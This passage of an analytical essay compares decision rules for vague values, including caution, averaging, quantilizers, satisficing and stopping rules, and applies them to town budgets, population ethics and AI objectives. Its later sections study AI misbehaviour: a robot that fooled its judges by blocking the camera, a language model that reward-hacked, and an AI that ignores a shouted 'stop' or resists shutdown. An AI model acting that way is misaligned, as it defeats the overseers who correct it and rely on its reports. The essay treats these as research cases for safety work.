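The problem is that a permitted option can score far below the best under one sharpening. Suppose a fourth plan, D, scored 9.9 under both sharpenings. Caprice would still permit A, which falls 8 short of the best under $t$, and forbid D, which falls 0.1 short under each. A critic can point this out without preferring either sharpening, because the comparison uses both. Bales makes a similar argument against the \$1. That option is tied for best under one sharpening, but a neutral critic can fault it by looking at how the options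 compare under both.

Defenders of Caprice can reply that the comparison assumes a common scale. If points under $s$ can't be compared with points under $t$, nobody can say that losing 8 under one is worse than losing 0.1 under the other. But the objection has some force even if we compare only ranks. If D came second among a million plans under each sharpening, and A came first under $s$ and last under $t$, it would be strange to forbid D and permit A.

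Williams suggests another reply in a footnote, which is that permissibility is only a thin evaluation, so a permitted act may still be biased, reckless or overcautious. Levi's worst-case step may then describe how to avoid recklessness. This reply concedes much of the objection, because if choosing A is reckless, the town has a reason not to choose it, whether or not we call it permissible. The reply also doesn't help with D, which Caprice forbids.

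### Keeping to earlier choices

A donor who chooses freely each time can end up with a sure loss. Suppose the donor is about to give 11 nights of shelter, but accepts an offer to give 30 hours of art classes instead, which is an improvement if an hour of classes is worth 0.5 nights. The donor then accepts an offer to exchange the classes for 10 nights, which is an improvement if an hour is worth 0.2 nights. Each exchange was permissible by itself, but together they replaced 11 nights with 10. Chang describes the same pattern for options that are on a par, and infers that earlier choices must constrain later ones.

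Williams handles this with a scoreboard that initially lists every admissible sharpening. Each act removes the sharpenings under which it was not permissible, and later acts must be best under one that remains. By accepting the classes, the donor rules out a rate of 0.2, so the second exchange is no longer permissible.

Consistency has a drawback for the town. The table shows the total scores after ten years if the town chooses a plan every year and the yearly scores add up.

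| Policy | Total under $s$ | Total under $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| A every year | 100 | 20 |
| C every year | 20 | 100 |
| A and C in alternate years | 60 | 60 |
| B every year | 70 | 70 |

Alternating between A and C is determinately worse than choosing B every year, so the scoreboard rightly rules it out. This prevents a sure loss, but the only options left are A every year or C every year. One arbitrary choice is therefore repeated for ten years, always favoring the same side, and the shortfall under the neglected sharpening grows from 8 to 80.

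How the agent picks the sharpening also matters. Williams supplements Caprice with a rule called Randomize, under which the chance of choosing an act equals the share of sharpenings that recommend it. If $s$ and $t$ have equal shares and many identical towns follow this rule, about half would choose A and half would choose C. Their average score would be 6 under each sharpening, compared with 7 if they all chose B.

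But a town that tossed a coin would break the rule, because the toss has an expected score of 6 on either sharpening, while the best plan scores 10. Williams distinguishes between choosing at random, which is a way of choosing A or C, and choosing to randomize, which is a third option and determinately not best. Both give the same chances of each outcome, and Williams finds it intriguing and puzzling that the rule treats them differently.

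The philosopher Adam Elga turned this into an objection. Suppose the town could wait a day before choosing between A and C, and would gain one point under each sharpening for waiting. Waiting seems clearly better, since it keeps both options open. But if the town expects to choose at random tomorrow, waiting has an expected score of 7 under each sharpening, while acting today can secure 10 under either, so Caprice forbids waiting.

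The most ambitious of Williams's several replies is called mind-making, in which an agent who picks a sharpening actually forms the corresponding belief. The agent also assumes that future choices will be rational, which means choosing A under $s$ and C under $t$. Waiting then scores 11 under each, and the problem disappears. The drawback is that each sharpening assigns certainty to a choice that the town knows has even odds.

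Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, defends permissive rules for people with imprecise probabilities by comparing their decisions to moral dilemmas. As Lennertz (2022) describes the position, such a person's state of mind includes both a set of probability functions and an identification with one of them. Applied to values, this is a criticism of Caprice, which allows an agent to act on a sharpening without identifying with it. It also suggests a different reason for consistency. If the town is bound by its identification with a sharpening rather than by its past acts, a sincere change of mind might free it to switch from A to C. The switch could still leave the town worse off, since five years of each plan give the same totals as alternating, 60 and 60.

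### Angst and hard choices

Chang doesn't think that hard choices are cases of indeterminacy, because they can leave a question open after the decision. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can put him in either group and forget about it. But someone who has to choose between repaying a debt and helping a village in urgent need may go on wondering whether they chose rightly. Chang calls this a "resolutional remainder" and argues that borderline cases don't have one.

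Williams replies that Jack's task is easy to forget because nothing depends on it. In a case with higher stakes, Alpha will enjoy some luxuries and then enter the cabinet. In return, someone must do forced labour, either Omega, who comes out of the cabinet, or a bystander called Beta. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta, for twice as long. If Omega is Alpha, Omega should do the labour. If not, both are innocent, and giving Beta the lighter labour is the lesser evil. The case is designed so that it is borderline whether Omega is Alpha, but deciding by coin toss would be callous, and Alpha could reasonably go on worrying afterwards.

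The mind-making theory explains this worry, which Williams calls angst. Alpha forms a judgement arbitrarily, and an equally reasonable person could form the opposite one and condemn what Alpha did. Since the same procedure can produce either judgement, Alpha must regard the procedure as unreliable, and so is tempted to reopen the question.

Angst gives agents a reason to avoid arbitrary judgements when they can, for instance by choosing a determinately permissible option if there is one. But if only the best plan is permissible, B is determinately impermissible, so angst gives the town no reason to choose it. On this theory, the town should choose A or C and feel uneasy about it.

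If Chang is right that such options are on a par, the one-sided plans A and C are still permissible, but now the compromise B is too. Chang holds that someone choosing between two options on a par may take either. If all three plans are on a par, neither A nor C is better than B, and there is no sharpening to pick that would exclude B. Parity is like maximality in this respect.

### Averages, worst cases and regrets

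Other rules use an option's scores under all the sharpenings together. Averaging selects the option with the highest weighted average score. Maximin selects the one whose lowest score is highest. Minimax regret selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. With the original scores and equal weights, all three select B.

Bales argues for Cardinal Hedging, a version of averaging, with a case in which being in the middle is not enough. Bertha, who cares only about herself, will enter the cabinet in a week. She can take \$100 now, have \$1,000 go to the person who comes out, or have \$50.01 go to herself and \$50.01 to that person. The table shows what Bertha gets.

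| Choice | If she survives | If she doesn't | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 now | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| \$1,000 later | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| \$50.01 each time | 100.02 | 50.01 | 150.03 |

Splitting the money ranks second under both sharpenings, so a rule that excludes only dominated options permits it. But compared with taking \$100 now, splitting gains 2 cents under one sharpening and loses \$49.99 under the other. Adding the values across sharpenings selects the \$1,000, which leaves Bertha with nothing if she doesn't survive. Minimax regret also selects the \$1,000, because it falls at most \$100 short of the best option under either sharpening. Maximin selects the \$100 now. A rule that combines sharpenings can therefore select a one-sided option if the gain on that side is large enough.

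Such comparisons need more than rankings. In Bertha's case, dollars are a common unit. Bales acknowledges that anyone who uses the sum must explain where its values come from and how they relate to ordinary utilities. The town has no obvious equivalent of the dollar. The next table shows what the rules select when we change the scale of $t$ without changing its ranking of the plans.

| Scale for $t$ | Caprice | Equal-weight average | Maximin | Minimax regret |
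|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | A or C | B | B | B |
| 100 added | A or C | B | A | B |
| Multiplied by 10 | A or C | C | A | C |

Averaging and minimax regret depend on the unit of $t$ but not on its zero point, because adding a constant to $t$ raises every plan's score equally. Maximin depends on both. Once the scores under $t$ are all much higher than those under $s$, the lowest score always comes from $s$, so maximin optimizes $s$ alone. Caprice does not use the numbers, which is an advantage when they mean little but a defect otherwise.

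Averaging also needs weights, and Bales notes that equal weights are open to question. If the person who leaves the cabinet is very similar to the one who entered, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the sharpening on which they are the same person.

Lennertz raises a related difficulty for beliefs. If a person with imprecise beliefs must always act on one particular probability function, it is unclear in what sense the beliefs are still imprecise. Similarly, a town that always maximizes the same weighted average behaves exactly like a town whose idea of welfare is that average, even if its officials may still call the concept vague.

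Minimax regret needs no weights, but adding a plan that the town won't choose can change which plan the rule selects. Suppose the town adds plan E, which scores 0 under $s$ and 16 under $t$. The best score under $t$ is now 16, so the largest shortfalls become 14 for A, 9 for B, 8 for C and 10 for E. The rule now selects C instead of B, although the scores of B and C haven't changed.

### What the rules do to the planner's population

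In the example of the planner with 1,000 units to share, welfare has a common unit and an empty world scores zero at every threshold, so we can compare the rules without inventing a scale. The table uses thresholds of 0 and 2 and gives them equal weight in the average.

| Rule | People | Score at $c = 0$ | Score at $c = 2$ | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caprice, picking 0 | 368 | 368 | −368 | 418 |
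| Caprice, picking 2 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 218 |
| Average | 135 | 270 | 0 | 98 |
| Maximin | 50 | 150 | 50 | 218 |
| Minimax regret | 159 | 292 | −26 | 76 |

The average of the two values is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_0(N) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(N) = N\left[\ln\frac{1000}{N} - 1\right] = V_1(N),$$

so averaging gives the same answer as a threshold of 1. A different weight would give a different threshold. With 90% of the weight on a threshold of 0, the planner creates 301 people.

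Under maximin, the planner chooses one of the one-sided worlds. A higher threshold subtracts more for every person, so any populated world scores lower at a threshold of 2 than at 0. The worst case is therefore always 2, and the planner optimizes for that threshold alone. This guards against adding modest lives but gives no weight to the value lost by leaving them out.

Minimax regret balances the two losses. The shortfall at a threshold of 0 falls as the population grows towards 368, and the shortfall at 2 rises as it grows beyond 50. They meet where

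$$2N = 367.9 - 49.8,$$

the difference between the best scores at the two thresholds, which puts $N$ at 159. The price is a world that counts as slightly worse than an empty one at the higher threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether creating such a world is worse than failing to create a good one, and minimax regret treats equal shortfalls of both kinds alike.

If we admit all the thresholds between 0 and 2 and weight them equally, these three choices stay the same, but Caprice permits every population from 50 to 368 instead of only two. Maximality permits all of those populations in both cases.

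For philosophers who think that truth comes in degrees, Williams favours choosing the option that is permissible to the highest degree. If we measure the degree by the share of thresholds at which a population is best, this rule selects 51 people. A population of $N$ people is best over a range of thresholds about $1/N$ wide, so smaller populations have wider ranges. (The range for 50 people would be wider still, but the limit at 2 cuts it short.) The winning population is best at only about 1% of the thresholds, which is hardly a reason to choose it. The rule also ignores how well an option does at thresholds where it isn't best.

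The exact limits of the range also matter. If the highest admissible threshold were 2.5 instead of 2, maximin would select 30 people instead of 50, the average 105 instead of 135, and minimax regret 135 instead of 159. Usage is unlikely to settle whether the limit is 2 or 2.5. All of these rules need an exact boundary to produce an exact population, and the vague concept doesn't have one.

### Averages that still pick a side

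Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI and human values, describes a case where averaging has no moderating effect. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, a robot can move one square per turn or stay where it is. One reward function gives it a point for each turn in the left square, and another gives it a point for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and can't learn anything more. It gets the highest average reward by going left and staying there forever.

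The town's linear sharpenings behave the same way. With a weight of 0.501 on $V_s = 0.6x + 0.4y$ and 0.499 on $V_t = 0.4x + 0.6y$, the average is

$$0.5002x + 0.4998y.$$

Every unit of money does slightly more good when it goes to enjoyment, so the whole budget goes there. The result scores 6 under $s$ and 4 under $t$, the same as if the town had ignored $t$. At equal weights, all ways of spending the full budget tie, and a tiny change in the weights moves the choice from one extreme to the other.

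Armstrong argues that the robot has done nothing wrong. If each reward function had an equal chance of being the more probable one, going to the more probable square would have a higher expected reward by either function than moving back and forth, which wastes turns in the centre. But this defence assumes that chance decides which function gets the larger weight. A town that sets the weights itself can't offer this defence to people who care about achievement, because their value had no chance of getting the larger weight.

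Armstrong suggests that we dislike the robot's behaviour because we know that our own values aren't linear. Doubling the friendship in a universe doesn't make up for removing all the fun. Even weakly diminishing returns make the robot keep going back to both squares. If each of the town's two goods is worth the square root of the amount spent on it, equal weights lead to an even split, which keeps 98% of the best score under each sharpening. Most of that 98% is due to the diminishing returns, since optimizing $s$ alone already kept 92% under $t$.

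Averaging also works better when a good compromise is available. Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 points by the first reward function and 0.5 by the second. Its average is about 0.6, so the robot prefers it to the left square, which averages 0.5. In another version, the available squares give 1.5 points by one function and −0.1 by the other, and the robot chooses a square that scores negatively by the less probable function. Averaging can therefore select an option that is bad under one sharpening if it is good enough under the rest.

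Armstrong also recommends putting reward functions on a common scale before averaging, so that one that is easy to satisfy doesn't dominate, but regards none of the standard methods as ideal. A simple method gives the worst available option a score of 0 under each sharpening and the best a score of 1. For the town, B still wins with an average of 0.63, while A and C each get 0.5. But adding a terrible plan that nobody would choose, which scores −90 under $s$ and 2 under $t$, changes the winner from B to C. The rescaled differences between A, B and C under $s$ shrink to almost nothing, and C averages 0.96 to B's 0.80.

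### Objectives that leave comparisons open

An AI system that makes high-stakes decisions would need a rule of this kind in its objective. Eckersley cites Broome's vague threshold as a reason not to give such a system a single exact ranking, and explores two alternatives. One is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and the other is a probability distribution over complete rankings.

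A partial order built from the planner's thresholds gives the same result as maximality. It rules out populations of fewer than 50 or more than 368 people, but it can't rank any two of the remaining 319 sizes, because the larger is better at a threshold of 0 and the smaller is better at a threshold of 2. A system with this objective needs a further rule, or a person, to make the final choice. If it takes the first permitted option it finds, it may return either of the one-sided worlds.

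A probability distribution over rankings contains more information and can be used in several ways. Drawing one ranking at random and acting on it is much like Randomize and leads to one-sided choices. Another method compares options in pairs and prefers the one that is more likely to rank higher. This needs weights but no common unit. If the ranking under $s$ has a probability of 51% and the ranking under $t$ has 49%, A beats B and C by 51 to 49, no matter how little worse B is than the best option under each ranking.

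Intermediate rankings change the result. Suppose the rankings under $s$ and $t$ have 45% each and the remaining 10% goes to a ranking that puts B first. B then beats both A and C by 55 to 45. In the planner's case, if every threshold from 0 to 2 is equally likely, a population of 135 beats any other at half the thresholds or more, because 135 is best at the middle threshold. Pairwise comparison and averaging agree in that case, although only averaging uses the scores. If the threshold is vague and not merely unknown, these percentages aren't probabilities of being right, and whoever designs the objective has to choose them.

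## Whether a cautious objective survives strong search

A search's objective can also be cautious, counting an option's low scores for more than its high ones. Steiner suggests this for an AI that has learned many models of a person's preferences. The AI could give more weight to the pessimistic models, or subtract something from an option's average score when the models disagree. Steiner adds that this caution would make no sense if one model were true and the AI merely didn't know which. In that case, the AI should update on evidence and average the models' scores. When no model is true, caution is a preference about how to handle borderline cases.

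### How caution removes one-sided options

Steiner's strange meal scores 2 under nine models of taste and 1,000 under the tenth, so it has a higher average than an ordinary meal that scores 8 under all ten. An AI that maximizes the lowest score would pick the ordinary meal instead.

The AI could instead maximize the average minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the scores. For an option that scores $h$ under one of $n$ sharpenings and a lower score $l$ under the others, this comes to

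$$l + \frac{h-l}{n}\left(1 - \lambda\sqrt{n-1}\right).$$

With ten models, the bracket is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds one third, so every extra point under the tenth model lowers the meal's score. At $\lambda = 1$, the strange meal scores −198 and the ordinary one scores 8.

That penalty can make the AI pick a determinately worse option. A meal that scores 9 under nine models and 1,000 under the tenth is better than the ordinary meal under every model, but at $\lambda = 1$ its penalized score is −189, so the AI picks the ordinary meal. Maximizing the minimum score over a finite list of sharpenings never does this, because an option that scores higher under every sharpening also has a higher minimum.

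An agent that maximizes its worst expected score across sharpenings can strictly prefer a random mixture to every option in it, which an ordinary maximizer never does. The one-sided plans A and C each have a lowest score of 2, but a coin toss between them has an expected score of 6 under each sharpening, so a town limited to those two plans would prefer the toss. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a mathematical post on worst-case objectives, proves that an agent can keep such a preference without any incentive to rewrite itself as an ordinary maximizer, provided it updates its objective in a particular way. The post also places the minimum in one family with the geometric and arithmetic averages. These three measures give plan A scores of 2, 4.5 and 6, respectively.

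*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to best-of-$N$ selection in language models. It lowers the scores of uncertain answers instead of keeping the selection close to the model's usual output. The penalty function is itself learned from one set of maths problems, and the study also tests it on other maths problems and on different kinds of reasoning. A strong search can still exploit any bad answer to which the function gives a low penalty.

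### A sharpening missing from the list

A cautious combination is as exact as any single sharpening, so a search can find options that score highly on it for bad reasons. Suppose the town can spend its 10 units on enjoyment, achievement or friendship. The three sharpenings on its list give enjoyment and achievement weights of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.6. All three also count friendship, with a weight of 0.1. A fourth sharpening, missing from the list, gives friendship 0.9 and the other two goods 0.05 each.

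| Spending on enjoyment, achievement, friendship | Scores under the three listed sharpenings | Score under the omitted one |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.5 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 3.2, 3.2, 3.6 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 9 |

Maximizing the minimum score over the listed sharpenings selects the even split between enjoyment and achievement. This plan gets at least 83% of the best possible score under each listed sharpening, but 6% under the omitted fourth one. A penalty for disagreement doesn't lower the plan's score, because the three listed sharpenings all score it the same. If the list included the fourth sharpening, maximizing the minimum would select the plan in the third row.

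The loss would be just as certain if no function on the list gave friendship any weight. The minimum of several functions that all rise with enjoyment and achievement also rises with both, so by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, maximizing it drives friendship to its lower bound. Neth makes the general point that a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure.

A longer list helps when the sharpenings have much in common. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, searching a million plans under one sharpening gives an expected score of 2.4 under any other. Searching under the average of three raises the expected score under an omitted fourth to 3.0, because averaging favours the shared part. A very long list would raise it to 3.4, still well short of the 4.9 expected for the best plan under that fourth. But in the friendship example, no money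 would go to friendship however many sharpenings were added that differ only about enjoyment and achievement.

### Vagueness about which sharpenings count

Whether the friendship sharpening belongs on the list may be a borderline question, because "admissible" is itself vague. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Williamson's complaint that a range of 0.2 to 0.5 is too exact becomes serious when the objective uses the minimum score, because that score often comes from the most extreme sharpening on the list and so depends on where the list's edge is drawn.

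The town could be cautious about this as well and include every sharpening that isn't clearly inadmissible. But "clearly inadmissible" is also vague, and each added sharpening can lower the chosen plan's score under the others. If there are 20 goods and the list includes, for each good, a linear sharpening that counts only that good, maximizing the minimum score leads to an even split, which gets 5% of the best possible score under each of these sharpenings.

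Maximin optimizes for the highest threshold in the range, so the planner with 1,000 units to share creates fewer people as the top of the range rises. Raising the top from 2 to 3 cuts the population from 50 to 18, and raising it to 4 cuts the population to 7. If the top is above 6.9, the planner creates nobody, because even one person with all 1,000 units would count as a loss.

In an average with linear value, the allocation still changes abruptly if doubtful sharpenings are given less weight instead of being simply included or excluded. The weights only move the point where the change happens. If the other three sharpenings share the remaining weight equally, friendship gets no money when its sharpening has less than 32% of the weight and all the money when it has more.

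### When caution covers the wrong uncertainty

Arbital's entry on Goodhart's curse, a term Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, makes a related argument about AI systems that are unsure what people want. The designers give the AI a formal target, such as an exact account of what human brains value, and the AI estimates that target. A cautious AI avoids options where its estimate is uncertain. The designers hope that these are also the options where the estimate differs from people's true values.

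A wide search tends to find the exceptions. In some, the AI has underestimated its own uncertainty. In others, it has estimated the target correctly but the target itself is wrong, and these cases become more common as the AI learns more. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI at first treats what people say as evidence about their brains, so a shouted warning can stop it. Later it scans a brain and works out that feeding people heroin is the best outcome under the designers' definition of the target. Because it is no longer uncertain, it learns nothing new from a shouted "stop!" and no longer acts cautiously.

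The designers could choose a target that even a very intelligent system can never become certain about. But if no evidence bears on the target, the system can't learn about it from people shouting objections either. The designers could also make the system uncertain over a range of values broad enough to include something close to the true ones, and strongly averse to anything that might be bad by any values in that range. Yudkowsky worries that an AI this cautious might never act. The programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the search would exploit any flaw in their definition of those cases.

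Vagueness changes part of this argument. A brain scan can't settle a borderline case, so caution based on disagreement between sharpenings doesn't fade as the AI learns more facts. But the gap between the formal target and what people care about still has a counterpart in the gap between the sharpenings on the AI's list and the admissible ones. An AI with a fixed list would also ignore protests, unless it treated them as evidence about what the list should contain.

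Steiner responds to the general pessimism by arguing that we can compare models with one another, even though we can't compare a model with unknown true values. This is right about models that someone has written down. It also gives some hope for models nobody has written down, because a missing sharpening isn't hidden in the way a true value would be. If the town publishes its even split, somebody can point out that it leaves nothing for friendship. The town can then add a sharpening and search again.

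The number of rounds needed depends on how much the list leaves out, and the process works only if people understand the plan well enough to object. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner says that human supervision works slowly while people understand what the AI is doing and fails dramatically when they don't. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to pick up a ball fooled its human judges by putting its hand between the ball and the camera.

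### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Limiting the search is another way to be cautious. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A less capable agent can use the same proxy to improve on the present, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. The model assumes a true reward, so it doesn't directly show that maximizing an admissible sharpening ends in catastrophe. But the result is still a reason to weaken the search rather than keep extending the list.

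Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a precise way to do this, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary options, such as the plans that human officials would propose. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

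$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% has at most a 1% chance of picking a disastrous one. A maximizer always picks a disastrous plan if that plan has the highest score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

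The bound is especially useful for vague values because it holds for every cost function at once. "Disastrous" can mean disastrous under any sharpening of those values, including one nobody has listed. The quantilizer doesn't require a true value, but it does require a base distribution in which disastrous plans are rare. If most ordinary plans neglect friendship, the top-ranked plans probably will too.

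Choosing $q$ takes more information. A plan's excess is the amount by which its score under $s$ exceeds its score under $t$, or zero if it scores higher under $t$. If this excess averages 0.01 standard deviations among ordinary plans and scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees the following.

| Fraction $q$ | Expected own score | Guaranteed expected score under $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
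| 3% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | −6.6 |

The best guarantee comes when $q$ is about 3%. Anyone can estimate the average excess if both sharpenings are written out and share a scale. If a sharpening is unwritten, the bound still holds, but nobody knows the average excess needed to calculate it. The guarantee is also weak unless the two sharpenings almost agree about ordinary plans. When their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average excess is 0.4, and no choice of $q$ guarantees more than the score of an average plan.

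The expected result at that correlation is better than the guarantee. A 1% quantilizer gets 2.7 under $s$ and 1.3 under $t$, but a maximizer with a million plans gets 4.9 and 2.4. Quantilizing therefore gives the town a worse result than maximizing under both sharpenings when they are positively correlated, but it limits the damage when they conflict.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when $s$ and $t$ differ little on average across ordinary plans but can differ greatly on individual ones. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans score 99 points lower under $t$ than under $s$, and the rest score 1 point higher. The differences average zero. But if the 1% are the plans that $s$ ranks highest, a 1% quantilizer always picks a plan that scores 99 points lower under $t$ than under $s$.

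Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, the score rewarded trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than agents that maximized the score. One quantilizer also clearly beat an agent that simply imitated human play at controlling a hopping robot. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

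*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* shows that quantilizing is a form of worst-case reasoning. A quantilizer gets the best worst-case result across all functions that are close to its score on average over ordinary options, however much they differ from it elsewhere. If the functions must instead be close to the score on every option in the base distribution, it is best to maximize the score. So a quantilizer suits cases where usage has made the sharpenings agree about most ordinary cases but little else.

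### Repeated choices

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a town has five parks, and one in ten ordinary yearly budgets includes the sale of a park. If ordinary budgets are independent from year to year, the chance of selling all five parks in five years is 1 in 100,000. But if the budgets that include a sale always score highest, a quantilizer that picks each year from the top tenth will pick one of them every year.

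The town could avoid this by ranking whole five-year plans and picking one at random from the top tenth. The chance of losing all the parks is then at most 1 in 10,000. But that single selection has to provide all the improvement for five years, so the yearly budgets can't be much better than ordinary ones.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers and similar agents to lose too much performance to be worth the added safety, because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning, harmful or not. In a discussion published by Forethought, a supporter of risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The supporter's own proposal is to give an AI diminishing returns, which is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

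### Aiming for good enough

A satisficer accepts the first option that passes some threshold. This suits vague values in one respect, because each sharpening can have a threshold on its own scale, so nobody has to compare a point under $s$ with a point under $t$. If the town requires at least 6 under each of its two original sharpenings, only the compromise plan B passes, with scores of 7 and 7.

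Satisficing still requires choosing thresholds. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which recommends satisficing for agents that must answer for failures, notes that a suboptimal result is not the same as a failure. It also says that an agent with several criteria must decide how to combine them when they conflict, and that thresholds may need to change with circumstances. "Good enough" is also vague, and a plan that passes every listed threshold may fail under an omitted sharpening. MIRI says that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to pass a threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to do so if delegating to a maximizer is rare in its base distribution.

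*aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes a more radical programme, whose members want to avoid utility functions altogether. They contrast this with quantilizers, which still rank options by a proxy. Without a function to maximize, the agent cannot push any one sharpening of vague human values to its extreme, but the designers still have to say what the agent should aspire to.

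### Staying near familiar options

Keeping the AI inside what Steiner calls the domain of validity requires a way to measure familiarity, but not knowledge of the true value. However, the AI can also optimize for the familiarity measure. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a language model to follow checkable instructions, with a bonus for answers whose probability under a reference model fell within a set range. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one limit of that range.

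| Version | Instructions satisfied | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| No lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 |
| No upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 |

Without a lower limit, the model followed more instructions but wrote strange and much worse answers. Without an upper limit, its answers became more probable under the reference model than before, but their quality fell and their average length rose from 485 to 780. Instruction following and answer quality both improved only when both limits were in place. Answers can apparently be too probable as well as too improbable, and the researchers had to set both limits.

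Arbital's entry warns that a search may likewise find loopholes in any imperfect definition of a "conservative" boundary. Staying near familiar options also means giving up whatever good the unfamiliar ones offer, which Steiner considers a serious drawback for anyone who wants to renovate the galaxy. Familiar options can also be bad. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* observes that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

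### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's advice, called "chill optimization", is to build the best proxy one can, optimize it until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. Someone must be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, but doesn't need to measure it. Neth acknowledges that this is hard when effects are delayed or when something else, such as a natural disaster, makes things worse. The method doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the start.

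In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a person who starts with 2 units of each can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty. Raising happiness further reduces beauty. If both goods count equally, the total peaks at 6, and the person should stop there.

Suppose a second admissible sharpening gives beauty only a tenth as much weight as happiness. Under that sharpening, things keep improving until beauty has fallen from 2 to about 0.9. Between those two points, it is indeterminate whether things are getting worse, so Neth's advice doesn't determine when to stop.

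An optimizer that steadily raises its score under one admissible sharpening never makes things determinately worse, so a person who stops it only when things get determinately worse would never stop it. It is safer to stop as soon as the score falls under any admissible sharpening. Karwowski and colleagues' rule does something similar for reward functions within a given angle, but the version for sharpenings needs no true value. However, it forbids every trade-off between sharpenings, even a large gain under one for a tiny loss under another, and the score can still fall unnoticed under an omitted sharpening.

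An early fall may also be temporary. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under certain conditions, expected true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-$n$ selection gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Stopping when it first falls avoids further loss in the first case but misses the recovery in the second.

Any stopping rule also works only if people can stop the system, and Neth notes that an AI might not let them switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that a system that maximizes expected utility has a reason to prevent its own shutdown whenever continuing would score higher. An AI whose objective leaves continuing and shutting down unranked lacks that reason, but a rule that permits either option would still allow it to resist shutdown.
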